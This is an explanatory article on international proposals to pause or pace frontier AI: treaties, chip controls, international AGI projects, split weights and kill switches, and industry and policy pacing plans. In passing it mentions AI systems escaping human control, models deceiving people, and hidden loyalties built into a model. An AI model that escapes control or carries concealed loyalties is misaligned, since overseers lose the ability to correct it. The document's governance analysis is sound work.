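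The remaining articles include surprise inspections modelled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a process for settling disputes, and protective actions against violators. Scher and colleagues propose introducing the system in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as past arms control agreements did. Governments could then take the less demanding steps now and the rest when they were ready. Possible conditions for ending the halt include several years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

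### What its supporters concede

The halt would delay useful AI, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments might abuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that on the present course between one and ten people might control superintelligence, which would be worse. This is a good argument against letting the race continue, but Plan A would also end the race, and it would not ask governments to decide which ideas people may study.

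They also admit that not destroying the chips makes it easier to break the agreement quickly. If leaders suspected a hidden project, they might have to choose between letting it build superintelligence first and abandoning the treaty to build it themselves.

Whether the draft agreement would work also depends on when it starts. In the July 2026 conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still maintained that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it then. But they originally designed the halt to begin before anyone had trained AI that could substantially automate AI development. By August, according to Anthropic, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research work. A halt that began now would have to include, from the first day, supervision of how people use existing models, which the draft's main text describes as more invasive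 than limits on training.

### Chips that can run models but not train them

The draft agreement relies on inspectors to check how chips are used. The ten-year "hardwired pause" that Holliday and other researchers proposed in October 2026 would rely partly on the design of the chips. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which can run approved models but are impractical for training. Until enough of these were available, governments would register the old chips and check that nobody used them for training. They would then phase the old chips out. Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who wrote the working paper with a team of 26, stresses in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that thieves and smugglers could not use the new chips to advance the frontier.

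Training requires more of a chip than inference does, because the chip must also calculate corrections to the weights, keep many intermediate results in memory while doing so, and save the new weights. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training and specialise in those needed for inference. Its makers could also configure it to run only models that had passed a safety standard.

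The most restrictive design builds the weights of a single model into the circuits, so training cannot change them. The article *Hardwired* describes an existing chip of this kind, the HC1 from the Toronto company Taalas. It contains a small Meta model with eight billion weights. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers in China, some of them at the chipmaker Cambricon, proposes a related design to save energy. Frontier models are far larger. At the HC1's density, a model with a trillion weights would fill about 125 chips.

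Few companies want such chips today, because a better model soon replaces the one inside. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, another co-author, point out in the newspaper Mint that a pause would remove this disadvantage. With no new frontier models, a chip built for an old one would stay useful for years. But nobody could easily repair the model, so if it turned out to have a dangerous flaw, its owners might have to replace the hardware.

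Inference-only chips would stop an AI system from training its successor, but a capable model could still use them to look for better algorithms. Anyone who had hidden some older chips could then use those algorithms to get more training out of them. A hardwired pause may therefore need some of the research restrictions in the MIRI draft, at least on what people ask approved models to do.

### The suppliers it depends on

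The supply chain for AI chips is unusually concentrated. The market shares below come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on industrial policy that includes some figures from 2021. The details on packaging and memory come from *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which is about enforcing AI agreements.

| Stage | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML (Netherlands) alone |
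| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss (Germany) alone |
| Most advanced logic chips | 92 per cent from Taiwan, almost all made by TSMC |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | TSMC, with no rival of comparable scale |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Finished AI accelerators | One company with about 86 per cent |
| Silicon wafers | Five companies with 90 per cent |

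A handful of governments could therefore stop the supply of new training chips. Shipping one of ASML's machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so it would be hard to buy one secretly. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can currently build a covert factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. Phone chips are made with some of the same equipment, but *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that they differ enough from AI chips for inspectors to let phone chip production continue while AI chip production stops.

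Including Taiwan in a treaty is diplomatically difficult because China claims the island and would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear material. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

China has come closest to building its own supply chain. Fithian says it can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. If China or the United States refused to take part, the other countries could slow it down considerably, but he thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than reaching an agreement to pause. The working paper studies only the case where both countries want to pause, provided each can check on the other.

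Supporters of chip controls disagree about what a cheat could hide. The LessWrong post *we need a hardware moratorium now* favours stopping production because it is "easy to hide a datacenter, hard to hide a silicon fab". Fithian thinks a data centre big enough to matter would also be hard to hide. Both can be right, because a few hundred chips fit in an ordinary building but a frontier training run does not. Stopping production doesn't address chips people have already bought, which *The Closing Window* finds considerably harder to track than new ones.

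Krueger reports that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. The AI Futures Project's figure is 98.5 per cent, which leaves more than fifteen times as many unaccounted for. Fithian is optimistic mainly because businesses deduct expensive equipment from their taxes, so nearly all of them report what they buy. Tax records work well for tracing chips bought by companies that had no reason to hide their purchases, but less well for finding a government's secret reserve.

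### Why a decade or more

In *Mint*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday expect that a pause could last "a decade or more". Training a model significantly better than Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Anyone cheating would have to divert those chips from profitable work and convince everyone that the chips were still doing it. No factory would be making replacements, and the registered training chips would gradually leave service. Fithian notes that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone.

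How long the pause can last depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite continued for ten years, a task that now needs 300,000 chips would need about five. The pause can last a decade only if progress in algorithms slows sharply, as it might once nobody can run large experiments. The three co-authors acknowledge that the length depends on efficiency, and that countries might not keep to the pause without a sufficiently complete count of existing chips.

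They also warn that the companies behind the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. The plan freezes the technology, so a newcomer could not train a competing frontier model, and public research would not help much without chips to use it on. The co-authors suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for declared, transparent work. These would make the halt less absolute, though someone would have to decide which experiments were safe.

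Among the co-authors, Krueger calls for an immediate and indefinite moratorium. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue only that a pause is feasible and could last, and say that policymakers should decide whether to have one.

### Dismantling the supply chain

*systematically dismantle the ai compute* proposes eliminating advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. It emphasises that no single employee knows how to make TSMC's chips because the knowledge is spread across the team. If governments broke up the team as well as the machinery, buying the equipment again would not be enough to start a new race.

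Decommissioning AI chips and their supply chain would slow a country that later broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that it might need a decade or more to rebuild them, whereas a country that broke the MIRI agreement would already have chips. They still chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. Dismantling would end much of that use, and it could also reduce the supply of chips for phones and other computers unless officials carefully separated the two kinds of production.

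The AI Futures Project uses the name Plan S for a shutdown, the alternative to its own scenario. Some supporters of Plan S hope it would gain more than 25 years. A reader of *AI 2040* asked why governments with enough resolve for Plan A could not destroy many of the existing chips, the factories and the lithography machines, and disperse the people who know how to make them, to guard against a new race if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo replied that governments might well have the resolve, and that this version of Plan S could be as good as Plan A or better.

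Kokotajlo worried about hidden projects. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little, because the legal data centres would have far more compute and better AI. Under Plan S, it would have no legal competitors. He imagined such a project in 2040, after ten years of talks about how to restart development safely. By then it would have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and would be a few years from automating AI research, while the rest of the world would have nothing comparable. He did not think it was obvious which plan would handle hidden projects better.

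A secret project would have some disadvantages under Plan S too, because it could not copy algorithms from public research and would struggle to replace chips that broke. Its possible size would depend on what share of the world's chips governments had found. If they had found 99.9 per cent, 100,000 chips could stay hidden only if the world had at least 100 million in total. If they had found 98.5 per cent, a total of fewer than seven million would be enough.

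## One international project, or shared rules for many

The MIRI draft lists a cautious development project under global monitoring as one possible way to end a halt. Other proposals would let such a project build frontier AI from the start and ban the work everywhere else. Plan A would instead have AI development continue at "multiple companies across multiple countries", a phrase quoted by Axios.

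The main argument for a single project is that it would have no competitors to race. It could pause for a year without falling behind, whereas even careful companies have to worry that a rival will be less careful. A single project would also be easier to guard. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. Governments could help twenty companies protect their weights, but each additional site would give spies another opportunity to steal them.

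### MAGIC, a monopoly on frontier AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the economically valuable work people do. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue that testing a finished model is too late if a model can become dangerous during training. Governments regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to build one, and Hausenloy and colleagues want the same for AI. Someone would have to watch each large training run and be able to abort it, which they think requires a single facility.

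MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of compute. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger runs, and would check each other's enforcement. To make the ban last, they would also keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to export chips, designs or manufacturing equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

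Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that people can understand and that have firm limits. They would first try to build a system that matches existing capabilities and that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly make it more capable, and if not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence so far for such designs. If MAGIC took the requirement of proof literally, it might never get past the first step, and the plan would then in effect halt the development of more capable models while research continued.

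The facility would be cut off from the internet. Scientists would each know only part of the work, have their private lives monitored, and risk prison if they leaked secrets. Even member states would not automatically see the results, because a method that makes a small, safe model more capable might also make a large one far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that this much secrecy is possible. The project kept its secret from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb.

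The United States and China might lead the founding group, and any other country could join. Most members would take part in the ban but not in the most sensitive research. In return, they would receive a fair share of what MAGIC produced, beginning with scientific results such as new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share. Profits from general-purpose AI might follow much later. The paper doesn't say how members would vote, and it leaves aside whether governments would agree to the plan. It allows for a network of fewer than ten laboratories if a single site stifled new ideas, though that would make security harder.

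The proposal's ban applies to training. Companies have trained models much stronger than GPT-4 since 2023, so a MAGIC founded today would also need a rule for who may keep and run them.

### Ban first, build later

Andrea Miotti, one of the three people behind MAGIC, returned to the subject a year later with a plan that puts joint development last. Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024), in *A Narrow Path*, divide the work into three phases:

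- **Phase 0, safety.** Countries pass laws that should keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The laws ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can escape human control, and agents with no clear bounds on what they may do.
- **Phase 1, stability.** International institutions keep the bans from collapsing under rivalry between states. They include a commission that sets the limits, a tribunal, and a joint laboratory called GUARD.
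- **Phase 2, flourishing.** Scientists learn to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people can build transformative AI and keep control of it.

The rule against AI improving AI drew the sharpest exchange when the plan appeared online. One reader thought it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The reply was that *A Narrow Path* applies the rule only to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by programmers, so most software would be unaffected. Another reader asked whether this included ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. It does, because training is that kind of optimisation. Spreadsheets and web browsers would be exempt, but the rule would still severely affect AI laboratories, now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

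*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also proposes that states first accept a limit on training and promise to negotiate in good faith over an organisation to enforce and update it. This would be quicker than founding MAGIC, because states wouldn't first have to agree on how to divide votes and profits. But if the negotiations dragged on while algorithms improved, the states would have no agreed way to tighten the limit.

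### Middle powers, pooled chips and a UN body

Countries other than the United States and China could also build frontier AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that these countries otherwise face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese models, a foreign supplier can cut them off, copy their data or raise the price. If they avoid those models, their economies and armed forces fall behind.

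The plan, which several of its contributors wrote at Oxford, relies on countries pooling their money. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries can share an expense that none could afford alone. The blueprint estimates that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion. These figures may be far too low. The blueprint's estimate for 2026 is $1.1 billion, while Anthropic's Amodei had expected $5 billion to $10 billion.

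The partners would start far behind the United States in computing power. In October 2025 the United States had AI clusters equivalent to about 1,079,000 H100 chips, while the other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them. The European Union plans five sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but the partners would still buy those chips mostly from American companies, so the US government could hold up the project. The blueprint presents recruitment as more promising, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But many of them would have to leave jobs in America, and citations are a rough guide to who can train a frontier model.

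Abecassis and colleagues expect a partnership to give its members more say over global rules even if it never takes the lead. It would add another frontier developer without slowing the existing ones. Because several governments would be in charge, it could be harder for any one of them to withhold the technology or decide alone how to use it.

Under a design from 2026, an international organisation would hold most of the world's frontier compute at a few monitored sites and develop AI there. It would begin with a strong executive, modelled on the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, which supervised the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbouring countries after the Second World War. As trust grew, states would get back more of the compute to run approved models, under quotas that might reflect population and need.

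Members could stop the organisation without its consent. A minority, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off the chips. The sites would also be far from cities, so that a state could bomb one as a last resort without killing many people. The low threshold would prevent a majority from shielding a dangerous project, but it would also let a minority threaten to switch off computing that everyone else's economy had come to depend on.

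The mildest of these ideas has the most political support. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which 22 political leaders endorsed, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. Hindustan Times (2026) reported that the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to consider a new institution that would write common standards and help countries check compliance. It would call governments together once AI reaches agreed levels of capability, which is a much weaker power than ordering a company to stop. The statement doesn't define those levels.

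| Design | Who decides | Who holds weights and chips | Who may leave | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Member states, by rules not yet written | MAGIC holds the frontier weights; members restrict chips elsewhere | No exit rule; export controls apply to states outside | No frontier training and few advanced chips |
| Middle-power partnership | Appointed managers under member governments | Data centres in member states; founders decide who gets the weights | Left to the founders | Possibly a research partnership or a licence |
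| Compute-holding organisation | An executive that member states can check | The organisation, with quotas for states later | A state that defects loses access, and others may disable chips it keeps | Pressure to join; members share the models and inventions |
| UN standards body | UN members, by rules not yet negotiated | Companies and their hosts, as now | Not settled; the call binds nobody | Scientific expertise and help with evaluation in every region |

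Withdrawal is the least developed part of these designs. A state that quit MAGIC would take home scientists who knew part of its methods, and non-disclosure agreements would give little protection once their own government wanted them broken. The compute-holding organisation is better prepared for a member leaving, but only because its members could destroy the chips.

### The order of steps in 1946

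Staged internationalisation means moving control step by step from companies and individual states to a group of states. Its closest precedent is the American attempt to do this with atomic energy. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, published a plan written by a panel of advisers. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the panel, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential scientist.

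The panel doubted that inspectors could monitor dozens of national atomic programmes, because the same plants could serve reactors or bombs. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work itself, leaving only safer activities to states. An enrichment plant run by anyone else would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended. The MAGIC proposal uses the same reasoning and would make every large training run outside the project illegal. The panel also wanted the Authority's plants spread among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have warning and plants of their own.

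The handover would happen in stages. The United States would first share the knowledge that other governments needed for the talks. The Authority would then survey and take over the raw materials, and later the production plants. The United States would keep its bombs until late in the process.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, kept most of this and added penalties for violations. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the control system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

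Either order would have made one side take the greater risk first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its programme while America still had the bomb. Under Gromyko's plan, America would have given up the bomb before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The veto mattered to Moscow because the United States could usually count on a majority in the UN. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

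The Baruch Plan might have failed even with better drafting, since Stalin had already made the bomb a priority. Acheson opposed its clause on the veto, which gave Moscow a reason to refuse and would have done little to restrain a great power that had decided to cheat. Rufo Guerreschi, who heads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, hopes that a better way of making treaties and President Trump's taste for deals will succeed where Baruch failed.

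The order of steps is harder to settle for AI than for nuclear weapons in one way, because a company that hands over its model's weights can keep a copy. Inspectors could confirm that an American laboratory had delivered its best model to an international project, but not that it had deleted every other copy. Chips are more like bombs, in that whoever hands them over no longer has them, which favours designs that move the hardware as well as the software.

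### A handover that worked

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States shared control of another strategic technology. In 1964 the United States founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to own a worldwide satellite communications network. Members voted in proportion to their expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the vote. New members together could never hold more than 17 per cent, so the American share could not fall below half.

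The allies still had some influence. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For matters such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days, so that the Europeans could not block a decision for ever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

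America got these favourable terms quickly because it promised to renegotiate them. It kept that promise, and new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped America's vote at 40 per cent and, after a transition that lasted until 1979, took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. By then the network had covered every inhabited continent for several years.

The United States had good reasons to keep its word. It wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory. Unlike satellites, superintelligence might make the country that controlled it strong enough to ignore its partners. The Soviet Union also stayed outside and set up a smaller rival, which mattered little for telephone calls but would matter a great deal for AI.

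### Who would control an international AGI project

A single project might create the concentration of power it was meant to prevent. It would hold the best AI in the world and have legal authority to stop anyone from catching up. Whoever captured it, whether a member state, its director or a few engineers, would have no rival. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists this risk among the main reasons for hesitation, but tentatively favours a project with rules to guard against it.

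The proposal is modeled on Intelsat. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would need permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project, a threshold a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft.

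The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that followed the rules would share 10 per cent, even if they didn't join, and would also get cheap access to some models. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only countries could vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

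The founders' consent is the stronger protection because any four of the nine founders can block a major decision. The two-thirds vote might offer little protection. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the count left out their non-voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could reach two-thirds by itself. The draft treaty at the end of Forethought's proposal requires only two-thirds of the votes, without the founders' consent. A government that copied the text unchanged could leave its allies with no say in major decisions.

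The draft treaty treats enforcement as a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes, and nobody can reach that share without the United States. The United States could therefore veto its own punishment if it broke the rules, and Baruch had wanted to make such vetoes impossible. Intelsat's temporary terms ended after nine years, but the draft treaty's would last until 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever came first. The partners might therefore have to renegotiate when they had the least bargaining power.

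### Keys and switches

Forethought also wants to divide physical control, because the United States could outvote its partners on most questions. The project would encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders one part. Decryption would require two-thirds of the founders, or six.

A standard technique called secret sharing can split the project's encryption key among its founders. The project chooses a random polynomial curve of degree five that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value, and gives each founder a different point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key. Five points are consistent with every possible value of the key, so five founders who pooled their points would learn nothing about it.

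This protects weights in storage. To run the model, the chips need the weights in usable form, and half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. A government that seized a data centre while it was running the model might be able to copy the weights. The proposal therefore gives the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches. The switches would have to work before the copying finished, and the host country would have to be unable to disconnect them. Forethought proposes the split weights only "if technically feasible", and the same condition should apply to the switches.

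Neither measure would stop the people who build the model from giving it a hidden loyalty. The draft treaty would allow members to forbid an AI that is loyal to one country or person, but someone would have to check the training data and code for signs of such loyalty. Experts from each founding country could do this if they had full access, but each of them could also leak the methods. MAGIC's strict secrecy makes this conflict worse. Plan A largely avoids it by publishing the research, but that would make public the methods MAGIC would keep secret.

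The voting rules could also be stronger. *Lit review of some international organisations* describes arrangements in which states with similar interests form separate bodies, each of which must approve a decision. An AI project could have one chamber with votes weighted by investment and another with one vote per country. The requirement for founders' consent in Forethought's plan is a small version of this, but it excludes everyone who joins later.

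The strength of the objection depends on what would happen without the project. In 2024 a US congressional commission urged a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. An international project, even one with an American majority, would add some checks compared with that programme. But if the alternative were several well-regulated companies, the project would remove competitors who now limit each other's power. Forethought acknowledges both points and favours the project on balance because a monopoly would be able to pause, even if only for a few months at a time.

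A monopoly can also speed up development. The same proposal would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to gain a lead big enough to slow down later. Its author would accept earlier AGI in exchange for more control over it. However, the project's managers might not use their lead to slow down, and the voting rules would leave many of the relevant decisions to the United States.

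States could also limit what the single project does. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would leave low-risk AI without international rules, license higher-risk systems under common standards, and allow only a joint laboratory to develop and run very high-risk ones. It would prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. Other developers could keep competing, but the laboratory would still hold the most powerful systems anyone was allowed to build, so it would need the same protection against capture as a project without these limits.

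## Preparing to slow down without pausing now

A treaty or an international project would take years to negotiate, and many people who build frontier AI want neither at present. They want governments to work now on ways to slow AI, but to use them only if the danger becomes clear enough.

### The employees' letter

Employees of the leading AI companies published the best-known request of this kind, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. They wrote that their companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that AI systems' capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They also wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. As Nolan reported, they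 did not ask any company to slow down yet.

The Next Web reported 1,134 signatories on the first day (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the blogger Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

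The signatories' comments on the letter's website show how little they had to agree on to sign it. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the laboratories to design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in. The letter is good evidence that people close to the research want the option of a slowdown, but it gives little indication of when they would use it, since it names no condition for doing so.

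### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the growth of capabilities now. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

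His first step is for each company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for others. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), competitors would need an antitrust waiver from the US government even to discuss such an agreement.

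The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, if the parties can verify each other's compliance. Amodei suggests a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compares with the SALT agreements that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. He would meanwhile keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. The steps don't have to happen in order.

Several rivals supported only part of the plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the first step, but Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that he wrote in a later post that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'". Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they had built.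 Holding back a model would protect the public from a dangerous product, but its developer could still use it privately to build a stronger one.

### What OpenAI has endorsed

OpenAI has called several times for international limits on AI, proposing different powers each time. In 2023 it suggested that governments could cap the yearly growth of frontier capabilities, and that superintelligence projects would eventually need inspections by something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* quotes its purpose as "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed". That wording covers a slowdown but not a pause, and doesn't specify whether the organisation could compel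 anyone to comply.

In a September policy text, OpenAI also promises to advocate compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". This commits the company to argue for a shared way of making that decision, but not for a body with the power to enforce it. A separate OpenAI proposal for technical standards covers capability measurement, human oversight of automated research and incident reporting. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, these standards would not automatically create licences or require approval before a model's release.

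On 22 November, Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to pass certain thresholds until they can monitor and understand AI behaviour better, as Rosario (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. He did not say where the first threshold should be. He would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. A model that gave the right word a probability of one in eight on average has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

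The measure is convenient because developers already calculate it. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports Pachocki's own concerns that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore respect the limit and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning.

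Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in an essay on 30 November. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. But they proposed relying on an agreement between companies and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. In June, by contrast, OpenAI had said in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules.

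### A legal speed limit

Amodei published a second essay on the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed five principles for a US law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

1. Companies assess the risks before they start training a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
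2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit the models, and officials can block one that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
4. A company waits about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator can extend the wait.
5. Safety standards rise with capability, and officials can stop the training or use of a model that falls short.

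The second and fifth principles would let a government halt one company's training run while the rest of the industry carried on. The fourth is aimed at the intelligence explosion, because a compulsory wait limits how quickly one generation can follow another. A 60-day wait would allow about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four.

The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as a generation. A company might release a large improvement as a series of small ones, each too minor to trigger the wait. Its researchers could also keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the rule would slow them by less than 60 to 90 days each time. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, which would allow up to 26 generations a year, so it is more useful as a test of the procedure than as a limit.

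No such law exists. The closest equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei regards these measures as similar to his first step, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Do Rosario notes that the Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections could revive efforts to pass safety rules, though Trump still opposes broad restrictions.

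### The Institute for Progress's preparations

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, turned the employees' request into 23 recommendations in August 2026. It found empirical support for their claim that AI research is becoming automated, but judged that the claims about serious risks, and about pacing as the right response, rest more on qualitative arguments. It therefore looked for measures that would be worthwhile even if the employees turned out to be wrong. Each had to meet five criteria:

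- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It delays the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research or its risks never arrive.
- It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

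A general pause today would fail the second and third criteria, and a pause by the United States alone would also fail the fourth. The institute instead defines pacing as a conditional rule. Experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute into safety research, defences against AI misuse, or products for customers. AI could still improve much faster than it does today if it stayed below the threshold, so people who signed the letter hoping for slower frontier development might not consider this a slowdown.

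Six of the recommendations deal with verification. Governments have no mature way to tell dangerous research from ordinary use, so a reliable agreement today would require them to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Pacing might then become "a euphemism for pausing". By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the verification technology that is missing.

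The institute wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would fund this work and give researchers the hardware they need. A single rack of advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million, so most universities cannot afford realistic experiments. The consortium would later build a complete data centre whose workloads outsiders could verify.

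It would also hold a contest in which each team gets a small cluster of AI chips, signs mock agreements about how to use it, and installs its own monitoring equipment. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without anyone noticing, or by proving that another team had done so. This is a sensible test, since equipment that works only when everyone cooperates would be useless in a treaty. But a cluster of less than a megawatt wouldn't reproduce every problem of a site hundreds of times larger, and the teams wouldn't have the resources of a national intelligence service. The institute also wants American intelligence agencies to learn where other countries keep their chips and how they use them, in case a deal has to come before the technology is ready.

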